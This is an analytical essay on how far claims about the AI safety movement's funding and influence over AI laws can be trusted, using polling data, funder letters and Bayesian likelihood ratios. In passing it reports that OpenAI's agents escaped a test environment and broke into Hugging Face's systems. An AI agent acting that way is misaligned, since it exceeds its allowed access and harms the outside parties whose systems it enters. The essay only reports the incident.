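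Another group of critics thinks the movement is too close to the AI companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants "humanists" to lead instead. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues from the left that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the philosophy because it justified their hoarding of wealth. If they are right, the industry has tamed the movement. According to the White House memo, the movement built the network that the industry's best-known safety advocate belongs to. The critics agree that the connection is sinister but disagree about which side is using the other.

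### What the $1 billion counts

The most quoted number in the dispute is $1 billion. In a November 2025 post on X, Sacks argued that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent that much on propaganda. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final.

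Weiss-Blatt's claim was broader than Sacks's. She said that donors had put over $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. Those efforts include technical research, and Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy has funded some of it at OpenAI and Anthropic. The total therefore includes grants for work such as making a chatbot more reliable, which isn't propaganda against AI.

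Weiss-Blatt explained the arithmetic in a post on X. Two summaries of public data gave totals of $500 million and $883 million. Neither included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Adding it raised both totals above $1 billion, to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

The $665 million was a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values it at $665.8 million and says that most of it became an endowment, which an organisation invests and spends slowly. The institute's own *Finances* page says only that part of it did. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026), other people had sent Buterin the donated tokens during a craze for joke currencies. He expected the institute to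 be able to sell only a small portion, but it reportedly raised about $500 million.

| | Lower summary | Higher summary |
|---|---|---|
| Without Buterin's gift | $500 million | $883 million |
| With the gift at its value when given | $1,165 million | $1,548 million |
| With the gift at what it reportedly raised | about $1,000 million | about $1,383 million |

"About $1 billion or more" is defensible as a total of what donors have given or set aside. It is much too high as an estimate of spending on public opinion, because it includes technical research and an endowment that the Future of Life Institute has yet to spend. It may also count some dollars twice, since grants to other organisations made up 49% of the institute's spending in 2024 and the total may include those organisations' income as well.

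The breakdown also fits poorly with Weiss-Blatt's description of Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor. On the lower summary, Buterin's gift exceeds all the other donations combined. Leaving it out puts Open Philanthropy far ahead but drops the total below a billion. Buterin also doesn't behave like a member of a coordinated network. By March 2026 he was publicly distancing himself from the institute's recent approach to AI policy and warning about large-scale lobbying.

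### Whether the money manufactured public distrust

Sacks cited polling as proof: 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with only 39% in the United States. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

A gap between two countries can't establish that, because China and the United States differ in press freedom, economic growth and much else. The same percentages appear in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which took them from an Ipsos survey. In that survey, optimism was 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, while Indonesia and Thailand were nearly as optimistic as China. If American donors had caused the gap, they would also have had to reduce optimism just as much in Canada and the Netherlands, but not in Southeast Asia. The AI Index also reported that American optimism had risen by four points since 2022, while safety funders were spending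 heavily.

The timing of the later backlash also fits poorly with Sacks's claim. Fortune (2026) recalled that when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, there was no public backlash that his warning could build on. Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup, which track opinion separately, all placed the turning point around February 2026. Money can take time to affect opinion, but unless the theory limits how long that takes, it will fit almost any date.

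People mostly object to things other than the danger safety groups talk about most, which also suggests that those groups did not create the distrust. Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly because of the environment and quality of life, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Gage counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, 40 of which went against the industry. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism and defends it, told Roytburg in 2025 that most people's worries are cheating, bias and lost jobs, which "are not the ones the billionaires talk about".

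A British experiment suggests that warning of extinction is a poor way to rouse people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the effective altruism movement's own forum, describes a preregistered test in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and reported how willing they were to act. Extinction scored 14 out of 100, the lowest of the harms tested. The post also notes that the campaign group PauseAI drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

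One recent result favours Sacks. By late September 2026, Forlini reported, a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. This is the safety community's own message, and most of the public now accepts some version of it. The community's years of work probably helped to make the idea familiar. But the poll also came after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems and after company heads had asked for a slowdown, and anyone watching the news could have drawn the conclusion without reading a donor-funded report. (It also came after the administration had begun calling the fear a hoax. If anything, Forlini noted, hostility to AI had grown since.)

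The safety groups seem to have followed public anger more than they led it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a surge of populist discontent with AI companies as a new opportunity for safety advocates, whose new allies didn't necessarily share their most extreme fears. If safety groups had created the discontent, some of it would presumably have matched their own priorities.

### From documented grants to inferred plans

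Several investigations in autumn 2026 tried to show that the safety community had organised the alarm about AI. Like the earlier stories about congressional fellows, they combine well-documented facts about grants and careers with a claim about intentions.

The most detailed claim appears in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), in the Stanford Review, a student publication. It alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in response two days later. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow automated AI development.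 Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

Most of Wang's investigation is about who is connected to those nonprofits. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, has had an account on the effective altruism forum since 2015, spoke at a conference of the movement in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from a fund belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. These facts are easy to check, and they show that Hedley has long been involved in effective altruism. But the connection to Bankman-Fried is much weaker than it sounds, because the fund collapsed along with his company in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley was a director and nearly four years before the letter.

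Wang also notes that Anthropic ranks among the top contributors to Lieu's campaign and to that of Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced another AI bill on the same day. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates directly, so these rankings add up gifts from employees and political committees. They can show that people at Anthropic like a politician, but not who suggested a bill.

Wang's charge of premeditation needs its own evidence, and the timeline provides little, because advocates with no plan would also have reacted to a spectacular security failure within a week. The advocates in this case may well have had a letter half-written and been waiting for an occasion, as campaigners on every issue do. A draft or planning message from before 21 July would show this. Wang's other charge, that effective altruists used the incident for their own ends, is easier to believe and much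 less surprising.

Links between organisations are weak evidence of a plan in a field with few funders. Suppose that one circle of donors supports six in ten AI safety groups, and that two groups picked at random help to organise a letter. The chance that neither group has the donors' money is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so an investigator has an 84% chance of finding a link to the donors even if the donors knew nothing about the letter. If former employers, conference talks and donors' donors also count as links, finding one is close to certain. A payment made for the letter itself, or instructions from a funder, would distinguish a plan from the ordinary connections in a small field.

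Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues from resemblance instead. It targets RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and says the AI safety field resembles the early "censorship industry", its name for the researchers who studied disinformation on social media. It notes that one AI safety researcher used to work on disinformation and that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders. Neither fact bears on whether METR's tests are accurate. The foundation became known for attacking disinformation research, and arguing that the same people have returned under another name gives it a new subject and gives its donors a reason to keep giving.

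The Washington Examiner reported in *From effective altruists to MAGA* that effective altruists were involved in the origins of Humans First, a group that appeals to Trump's supporters. Some of Trump's allies wondered whether it was "astroturf", a campaign that rich sponsors disguise as a popular one. More than 60 figures loyal to Trump, including Steve Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The group's origins are a fair subject for reporters, but Bannon has a large audience and doesn't need a donor's permission, and the sponsors' role doesn't show whether the signatories would have taken the same view without it.

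### Who amplified the attacks

Some defenders of the safety community have made the same accusation against its opponents. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, asked whether the September attacks were themselves a coordinated campaign. The article appeared in Model Republic, a newsletter about the AI industry and its politics.

Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts from X and to identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine themes, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. Posts on each theme jumped just after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, an employee of Anthropic, resigned with a warning that drew 173 million views. Johnston concluded that much of the material came from an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House,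 to Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm, and to political groups including Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action.

He acknowledged that his analysis covers mainly one platform and that some of the commentators had uncertain links to the industry. Others who posted heavily had no known links, including a few on the left who regard talk of AI danger as the industry's own hype. He also conceded that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

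Johnston's method also can't show what share of all the criticism came from the accounts he studied, because he chose them for promoting the attacks. He can count their posts, but if thousands of unconnected people were saying the same things and each posting less, his sample would miss them. A burst of criticism was to be expected after a post with 173 million views, with or without a campaign, just as a burst of advocacy was after the Hugging Face break-in. An "overlapping web" of industry accounts is the same kind of evidence as Wang's web of effective altruists and should be discounted to the same degree.

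Johnston's publisher also has a stake. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for accountable AI development and lists countering "corporate propaganda" among its aims, so an article exposing such propaganda benefits the group. Still, the analysis establishes that political organisations with a financial interest actively helped spread the attacks, and readers who see the charge against effective altruism on X should know that.

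Opponents' organisations also exaggerate their own strength. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* followed up an announcement that Innovation Council Action, which Sacks had endorsed, would spend $100 million promoting Trump's AI agenda. It found a defunct political committee and a YouTube video that had flopped. An announced budget is no better a guide to the opponents' influence than to the safety community's.

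### When opponents call the community weak

Opponents don't always overstate the safety community's power. In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, described the effective altruist and AI safety lobby as angry that it had lost influence and credibility. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports his complaint that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using its influence in California to slip in rules that would bind every other state. Sacks similarly accused Anthropic of driving the state laws. Krishnan's two claims can both be true, since a lobby could lose its access in Washington and keep it in Sacramento. But both also suit a White House official, who can say the lobby has been beaten in Washington while warning that it is still dangerous in states the White House doesn't control.

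The devil shift alone wouldn't predict claims that an opponent has lost its power, but strategy would. By calling the lobby discredited, opponents can tell a wavering legislator that it is safe to ignore. Williams, who wants a different group to lead, argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the AI industry to stop it, which also implies that they have little power over the industry.

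An evaluator therefore can't discount every hostile source on the assumption that it overstates the community's power. The evaluator has to ask what each speaker needed the audience to believe on that occasion. A claim of weakness from an opponent who usually warns of the lobby's power would be informative if making it hurt the speaker's interests, but Krishnan lost nothing by making such a claim.

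### The accusers' best case

One serious complaint doesn't depend on any alleged plot. The safety community gets a lot of money from a few people, and the public often can't see that funding.

The safety community has also moved well beyond research. Gage reports, using election records up to 6 November 2026, that political committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the midterms. Committees on the technology investors' side spent $27.9 million of this, and committees backing AI safety or populist limits on AI spent $44.4 million. This counts against the picture of underfunded academics facing a rich industry. But the comparison leaves out lobbying and other money, and the Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the election. Some of that came from Anthropic, which has backed regulation, so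 the gifts can't all be counted as money against regulation.

More money may be coming. Pirate Wires (2026), in a hostile article, estimated that founders and staff of AI companies had pledged shares worth well over $100 billion to philanthropy. A pledge is not yet a grant, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. But TNW pointed out that the money originates in the same handful of companies that the safety groups are supposed to scrutinise, whether it arrives from founders, employees or corporate budgets, and this dependency should trouble the movement's friends as much as its enemies.

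The critics' strongest argument is about disclosure. The Tarbell Center pays the salaries of journalists who cover AI in established newsrooms, and the Future of Life Institute is one of its funders. The Washington Examiner noted in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* that NBC had disclosed this arrangement beside a fellow's work. Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors have any control over what fellows write and that it doesn't select them for their views. Both statements may be true, but readers can weigh them only if the newsroom mentions the arrangement. Safety groups have also backed online videos, and viewers likewise need to be told about that backing to take it into account.

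Critics also quote insiders. Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* collects posts in which prominent effective altruists discussed presenting the movement to newcomers as a charity for the world's poor. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2015 that supporters of work on AI risk should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Jan Kulveit, who ran a summer programme for the movement, said in 2018 that the gap between its public material and its core beliefs somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church". People rarely say such things about their own side unless they mean them, so the posts are good evidence that some leaders chose their public message with care.

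Weiss-Blatt concludes that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and recruits, but her own material suggests less planning and secrecy than that. MacAskill wrote publicly on a forum in 2012 that existential risk dwarfs poverty as a cause, and a 2019 guide told members to mention a range of causes so that newcomers wouldn't feel tricked. The quotations also concern recruitment, and none mentions a law. Still, they give the public a reason to ask who funds an apparently independent group, reporter or video that raises the alarm about AI. If the same few donors support them all, readers may mistake their warnings for separate confirmation, even if nobody planned it that way.

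## Why advocates and funders overstate or play down their own part

The effective altruists whom Weiss-Blatt quoted were deciding how to describe their movement to newcomers. Advocates and funders make a similar decision whenever they describe their effect on a law, and their incentives depend on the audience. They have reason to overstate their part to donors, who hope to hear that a grant changed something, and to play it down in public, because a senator would rather people believed the bill was the senator's own idea.

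### Different audiences for the same work

Donors, recruits and members reward groups that claim credit. Leicht, in *The Flood*, an essay about the money that employees of AI companies may soon give to politics, describes how this feeds on itself. The biggest advocacy networks build up connections and track records, which help them to raise more money. A track record depends partly on whose story people believe. In 2026 rival political committees fought over Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress. By Leicht's account, supporters of AI safety put $19 million behind Bores, and Leading the Future spent heavily on the other side. The winner was Micah Lasher, whom Leicht calls the presumptive nominee from the start. The result is therefore poor evidence that Leading the Future's money beat Bores, though the network could easily tell donors that it did.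 (Leicht wants donors to back a wider range of safety groups, and so has a reason to be unimpressed by the existing ones.)

Advocates and funders do better to play down their part when the audience is lawmakers, reporters, ethics offices or opponents. The Senate offices that answered Politico's questions in 2023 mostly insisted that the senator decided policy, and an adviser who publicly claimed otherwise would embarrass the office and might lose access to it. A fellow whose salary came from a donor and who boasted of writing a bill would also give ethics watchdogs their best evidence of a conflict of interest.

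The same organisation often has to address both kinds of audience. RAND says publicly that it does not advocate for specific policies, but the Washington Examiner reported that its chief executive told an internal meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had informed new export controls and a coming executive order. Campaign groups such as Encode have less reason to play down their influence, since volunteers and donors like to join a winning side.

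### The angel shift and self-rated influence

Some of the exaggeration is sincere. Political scientists use the term angel shift for a group's tendency to overrate its own power and virtue. Its counterpart is the devil shift, which is why the researchers who studied Lake Tahoe expected people to rate themselves as less influential than others rated them. An angel shift would produce the opposite pattern, but one person can show both. An advocate may feel weaker than the opposition in Congress as a whole and still overrate how much a single briefing helped the one bill that passed.

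Interest groups' survey ratings of their own influence can be too high or too low, so there is no simple rule for correcting them. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008), a review of research methods, explains why. An association may exaggerate its influence to show members that its work matters, or play it down so that rivals don't organise against it. Ratings of other groups can be strategic too, because a respondent may understate a competitor's influence, or exaggerate it to provoke a public backlash. In European trade policy, campaigning organisations complained that business had far more influence than they did, and business lobbyists complained of the reverse. At least one side was wrong, but the survey answers alone can't show which, or whether anyone was being insincere.

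Advocates and funders can also misremember their part. People tend to see connections between events that had little to do with each other, and to read what they know now back into the past. An advocate who briefed a senator's staff in March and saw a similar clause in a bill in May may honestly remember the briefing as the cause of the clause.

Insiders can also choose what to count as influence. Dür describes an oil companies' forum that opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills. The fund was never created, and the forum also got decisions moved to the international level. The researcher who studied the case still judged the forum not particularly influential, because its effect "only touched upon technical questions". Dür thought a group that gets what it wants should count as highly influential. The two agreed on the facts, so an AI safety group with a similar record could call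 itself powerful or marginal without saying anything false.

### What Coefficient Giving claims credit for

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, published in March 2026, shows how one funder claims credit for different causes. Listing the organisation's biggest wins, chief executive Alexander Berger wrote that its housing grantees "led the charge" on New York City's zoning overhaul, known as City of Yes, and California's SB 79. On AI, he wrote that the organisation "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" and supported people who went on to do important work in technical research and governance, but he named no AI law.

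The omission stands out because Governor Newsom signed SB 79 and the AI law SB 53 within a few weeks of each other in autumn 2025. Berger's staff drew up the list of wins for the organisation's name change that November. That could explain why the list leaves out New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December, but it doesn't explain why it leaves out SB 53.

Two years earlier, Berger (2024) had made bolder claims in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*. He wrote that grantees had contributed to the US executive order on AI, and that without the organisation's work to build the field, "policymakers would have been slower to act". In the next review, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) noted the veto of California's SB 1047 and wondered whether "avoidable oversteps from safety advocates" had contributed to the backlash against AI regulation.

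| Review published | Credit for housing | Credit for AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Grantees "helped drive" reforms in Washington state and California | Grantees "contributed to" the executive order and Britain's AI Safety Summit |
| March 2025 | A grantee "played an important role" in City of Yes | None for a law; progress in 2024 was "disappointing" |
| March 2026 | Grantees "led the charge" on City of Yes and SB 79 | "Jumpstarted the field"; no law named |

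The housing claims also grew. City of Yes had already passed when Berger wrote that a grantee had played an important role in it. A year later, he wrote that grantees had led the charge. He didn't explain in either review what they had done to help it pass.

The silence about AI laws in 2026 has at least four possible explanations. General modesty is the least likely, because the rest of Berger's letter isn't modest. He wrote that the organisation had "crushed it" in preparing to give more, and claimed credit for better lives for over 3 billion farm animals. He did give away credit for a malaria vaccine, but much of it went to Katharine Collins, who co-invented the vaccine as a student and now works for Coefficient Giving.

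Caution is a more plausible explanation. In 2024 Berger was already answering critics who alleged "undue influence" over the AI debate, and by March 2026 White House officials had spent months accusing the safety community of slipping rules into state law. Claiming credit for SB 53 would have given those officials a quotation to use. But Berger had named the executive order only five months after Politico's investigation of Horizon, so bad publicity didn't always silence him. By 2026 he also had a simpler reason to leave the order off a list of wins, because President Trump had revoked it.

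Another possibility is that the grantees had no comparable win, or that Berger doubted they did. He called 2024 disappointing, which a funder has little to gain from saying. But he said this before SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so it doesn't show what he thought of either.

The grants may also have had different aims. In housing, the organisation backed campaigners from early on. In AI, Berger wrote, it mainly funded talent pipelines and early-stage research centres at first, because the field was small. A funder that paid to train researchers will naturally count researchers when it reports its results. Open Philanthropy's earlier description of its AI governance grants fits this, since it lists scholarships, career advice and training for governments. But it also mentions advocacy, so any difference in aims is one of degree.

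We would expect the letter to leave out AI law under any of the four readings, so the omission doesn't help us choose between them. Coefficient Giving probably knows more than it has published. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a call for job applicants, its staff cite "special funder access to private information about grantees and grantee impacts". Internal assessments of what each grantee did on SB 53 would help show which reading is right. If they described a decisive part in the bill, caution would look like the best explanation for the letter's silence, but if they showed no effect, the silence would need no explanation.

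A funder's modesty can also make it harder for outsiders to see who paid for what, even when it is considerate toward other donors. Donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, supplied about 15% of the money that the organisation raised or directed in 2024. Berger explained in 2025 that the organisation's public database generally leaves out their grants, partly to avoid taking "undue credit".

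### Horizon's account of itself

Horizon says it takes no policy positions, and it told the Washington Examiner in 2025 that host organisations entirely determine what fellows work on. But in a 2022 document about the fellowship, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider people who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, while also valuing ideological diversity. This language no longer appeared on Horizon's fellowship page by October 2023, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

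The statements don't contradict each other, because someone can think catastrophic risk matters without taking a position on what the law should be. A fellow who thinks so may still oppose licensing or export controls. But the interest could affect which dangers a fellow mentions to a senator, and Horizon's critics worry about that. Critics like Raji, a Berkeley researcher, charge that attention to speculative dangers crowds out present ones, and Horizon answers a narrower charge when it says that it takes no positions.

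The word "consider" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the programme preferred such applicants or only that it welcomed them among others. Both Horizon and Open Philanthropy deny screening for beliefs about long-term risk. The deletion does little to settle the question, since Horizon might have dropped the language because its policy had changed, because it was now independent of the funder that wrote it, or because the wording looked bad.

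A group of fellows can lean one way even if the programme doesn't screen for belief. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism opportunities board, puts the programme under "Global catastrophic risks" and advertises a "100% placement success rate". The board chose that category, so it isn't an admission by Horizon. But if half of the applicants come from places like this board and Horizon picks without regard to belief, about half of its fellows will come from them too. Horizon has the application files, which outsiders lack, so it could test its denial that it screens for belief by checking whether equally qualified applicants with and without an interest in catastrophic risk got places at the same rate.

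Horizon also has donors to satisfy. Founders Pledge tells them that more funding "can secure additional impact" and points them to a list of fellows and their accomplishments. That claim is compatible with neutrality if the impact is a better-informed government. But a donor who hopes for stricter AI laws may take the list as a sign that Horizon helps bring them about, and neither charity has much reason to correct that impression.

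### Accounts of failure

People tend to trust an organisation that admits it failed, because the admission seems to be against its interests. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strict rules on advanced AI, including licensing, closed in 2025 when its money ran out. A former employee, describing the closure, said the group had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and that three offices had accepted its edits to draft bills. The employee didn't name the bills or say that any became law, and conceded that nobody really knows what the group achieved.

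The same employee credited the group and its allies with changing the press's view of organisations linked to effective altruism from billionaires' pet projects to defenders of the public interest. This claim is close to a pure case of the angel shift, since it concerns both the group's power and its virtue. Even if press coverage did improve, some outlets remained critical, such as the Washington Examiner, which published its article on Horizon's influence in November 2025.

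The employee blamed the closure partly on the group, which had hired too quickly, put people in the wrong jobs and never settled on a direction. The employee also blamed funders for demanding too much of advocacy groups and favouring research, the field many grantmakers come from. People who knew the funders persuaded the employee to put more weight on the group's mistakes, which is some evidence that the account is honest.

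Still, both explanations support the appeal that follows, which asks for donations to advocacy and for someone to found a successor. Other donors can provide the money if the funders were too strict, and a better-run group might succeed if this one failed because of bad hiring. The appeal would be weaker if lobbying Congress about catastrophic risk achieves little even when a group does it well. The employee allowed that the group may not have been very effective, but spent much longer on the other explanations. The funders who turned the group down presumably think their judgement was sound, but funders seldom explain a rejection in public.

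Criticising other advocates can also imply that they had influence. The group's executive director criticised others for pressing the Biden administration for an executive order without first winning Republican support, which he thought made later laws harder to pass. He assumes that those advocates helped bring about the order. A rival inside the community therefore has a reason to overstate their influence, much as an outside opponent does, though he wants donors to draw a different conclusion from it.

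The Center for AI Policy left an unusually full account. Most groups that close stop publishing, so the surviving record makes advocacy look more effective than it was. Suppose 20 groups each back a different bill, and each bill has a 20% chance of passing whatever the group does. About four bills will pass. If the groups behind them attract donors and write up their victories while most of the others close, someone who reads only the published histories will see almost only successes, even though no group affected whether its bill passed.

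Funders' histories have the same gap. Coefficient Giving points to its first grant to what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The grant was for $250,000, in 2019. The programme's first class had five fellows, and it now trains around 100 at a time. Berger observed that many of the best grantees didn't look promising at the start. To judge whether Coefficient Giving is good at spotting such grantees, readers would also need a list of the early grantees that looked equally unpromising and stayed that way.

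Most of the mistakes Berger has admitted consist of doing too little of something good, such as moving slowly on lead poisoning, hiring slowly, and spending too slowly on technical AI safety. A prospective donor can easily forgive those. The clearest exception is Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford that Open Philanthropy helped to buy. Berger had little to gain by bringing it up again, but he wrote in 2024 that he should have objected to the grant, because a purchase that people could mock as an "effective altruist castle" had hurt the reputation of many who had nothing to do with it.

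### Evaluators with ties to the people they assess

Donors who want a second opinion on a safety group often have to ask someone who knows the group well. Jason Matheny, who has led both CSET and RAND, once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner. These roles have given him rare knowledge of all three organisations, along with unusually close ties to them.

In the 2026 letter, Berger praised MATS as an early bet that had paid off and disclosed in a footnote that his wife had joined its staff in December. He cited the programme's own report that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Readers who know about the tie can examine that figure more closely. Regardless of the tie, the figure doesn't show how much MATS added, because MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants and many of those it accepts might have entered the field anyway. A comparison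 with rejected finalists, like the People Lab's for government fellowships, would be a better guide.

Evaluators who investigate AI companies also depend on funders, who can have a stake in the findings. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* looked at Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR. Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood $36.6 million the previous November. An investigator funded by a philanthropist is probably freer to criticise OpenAI than one funded by OpenAI. But safety funders look wiser when AI proves dangerous, so the grant could create pressure to find more danger. The next wave of donations may come from people who own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which could create the opposite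 pressure.

People who estimate a safety group's effect on a law can also have reasons to overstate it. An evaluator whose employer hopes for a grant from Coefficient Giving has a reason not to call the funder's last grant wasted. Friendship can have the same effect, since it is unpleasant to report that a former colleague spent three years on a bill that would have passed anyway.

Readers can learn from a disclosure which way an evaluator may lean, but not how far. Disclosure also leaves out assumptions that everyone in a field shares. An evaluator can list every grant and every friend and still assume that more people working on AI safety means more influence on law.

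Hiring an outsider removes some of these ties, but the outsider needs interviews and internal records, and the people under review decide which to provide. Experts' views may also depend on what insiders have said. Dür warned that expert observers may repeat the findings of earlier studies, or let one famous case shape their view of a group's influence in general. A reviewer from a watchdog group that campaigns against the donors also has a stake in the findings, though a different one from the insiders'.

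Reviewers would learn more from records that nobody could select with hindsight. Berger wrote in 2025 that the organisation's grantmaking staff forecast the main outcomes of the grants they approve and track the results. The organisation could give an unaffiliated reviewer every forecast for its AI policy grants, including grants to groups that later closed. The reviewer would then see what the funder had expected before anyone knew which bills would pass, for failures as well as successes. To measure counterfactual influence, though, each forecast would need to give the bill's chance of passing both with and without the grant.

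## How far a motivated claim should move an estimate

Accusers, advocates and funders all have reasons to slant their accounts of who shaped AI laws, but ignoring everyone with a motive would leave few sources. It is better to ask how much more likely the speaker was to make a claim if it is true than if it is false. If the speaker would have made it either way, it is hardly evidence, however confident it sounds.

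### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio expresses that comparison as a number. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. To use it, an evaluator starts from a prior probability, which is how likely the hypothesis seemed before the evidence arrived, and writes it as odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Bayes' rule then gives

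new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

and dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds turns them back into a probability.

The hypothesis is that some provision of an AI law would have failed without a particular safety group. Each row below starts from a prior probability of 20%, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Statement | Chance of hearing it if the group was necessary | Chance of hearing it if the group wasn't | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
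|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent accuses the group of being behind the provision | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
| The group boasts of the provision to donors | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 29% |
| Someone makes a costly admission that the group was necessary | 30% | 3% | 10 | 71% |

With these numbers, the opponent's accusation raises the odds to 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, which is a probability of 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or about 23%. The silence of Senator Banks's office about its Horizon fellow had the same effect in the earlier calculation.

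An admission against interest might come from a senator's aide who had taken credit for the provision and later concedes on the record that the group supplied it and that the office would otherwise have left it out. Most aides in that position would keep quiet, so the chance of hearing the admission is only 30% even if it is true, but hardly any aide would make it falsely. When the group was necessary, the accusation is three times as common as the admission. It is still much weaker evidence, because it is nearly as common when the group wasn't necessary.

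A motive matters because it raises the chance of hearing a claim when it is false. A group that needs donations will sometimes take credit for a provision it had nothing to do with, so that chance is 50% in the table. If the group did not need donations and claimed false credit only 10% of the time, the same claim would have a ratio of 8 and would raise the estimate to 67%.

### Testimony in case studies

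Political scientists face the same problem when they use interviews to explain a single event, such as a legislature passing a reform. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, advise treating the evidence as "source S stated X" rather than as X itself. They imagine a president's close adviser who says that Congress negotiated over pensions because the president had appealed to the public. The adviser has little reason to say anything else if that is true, but a strong reason to tell the same story if the president's chief of staff actually bribed the legislators. The incentive to lie depends on which explanation is true, so an analyst can't rate the adviser's honesty once and apply that rating to every claim.

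Denials work the same way. Suppose that if a fellow had been decisive, 85% of offices would still insist, as Senator Heinrich's did, that the senator makes the decisions, and that 95% would say so if the fellow hadn't been. The ratio is about 0.9, so an evaluator who started with a 20% estimate that the fellow was decisive should lower it to 18%.

The strength of evidence also depends on which rival explanation is being considered. Fairfield studied a Chilean reform of 2005, in which the right-wing opposition accepted the repeal of a tax subsidy that favoured the rich. She argued that the opposition would have lost votes by defending the subsidy, because the president had publicly linked it to inequality during an election campaign. Members of the governing coalition told her that the right had blocked the same repeal several times before. Fairfield and Charman judged this about 1,000 times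 likelier under her explanation than if Chile's consensual party system had produced the agreement, since that system had also existed on the earlier occasions. But they judged it only about twice as likely under her explanation as under the explanation that the right's supporters had come to own fewer of the subsidised assets.

For the same reason, the claim that "the safety group wasn't necessary" is too vague to test. If the rival explanation is that a senator thought of a licensing scheme alone, a close resemblance between the senator's bill and the proposal that RAND's Jeff Alstott had circulated would be surprising. If the rival explanation is that the senator got the idea from Sam Altman, who was also urging Congress to adopt licensing, we would expect a general resemblance, and only shared details that Altman hadn't proposed would be evidence of Alstott's influence.

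One of Fairfield and Charman's ratings shows how much the method still depends on judgement. The former president and a finance official had both told Fairfield that the government's argument about inequality had been decisive. This flattered the government and embarrassed the opposition, and the researchers acknowledged that such informants might say it even if it were false. They still rated it at 10 to 1, because they trusted the informants' knowledge and sincerity. That is as high as the self-damaging admission in the table, which seems generous for a claim of credit. Fairfield had at least met the informants, but an evaluator who has only a press statement or an annual letter can't rely on personal trust and should probably choose a ratio nearer 2 to 1.

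Professional evaluators have adopted the method. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2016) use it in *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* to test "contribution claims", or claims that a programme contributed to an outcome. Contribution is easier to establish than counterfactual influence. If six groups lobby for a law and any five would have been enough to get it passed, all six contributed even though none was necessary.

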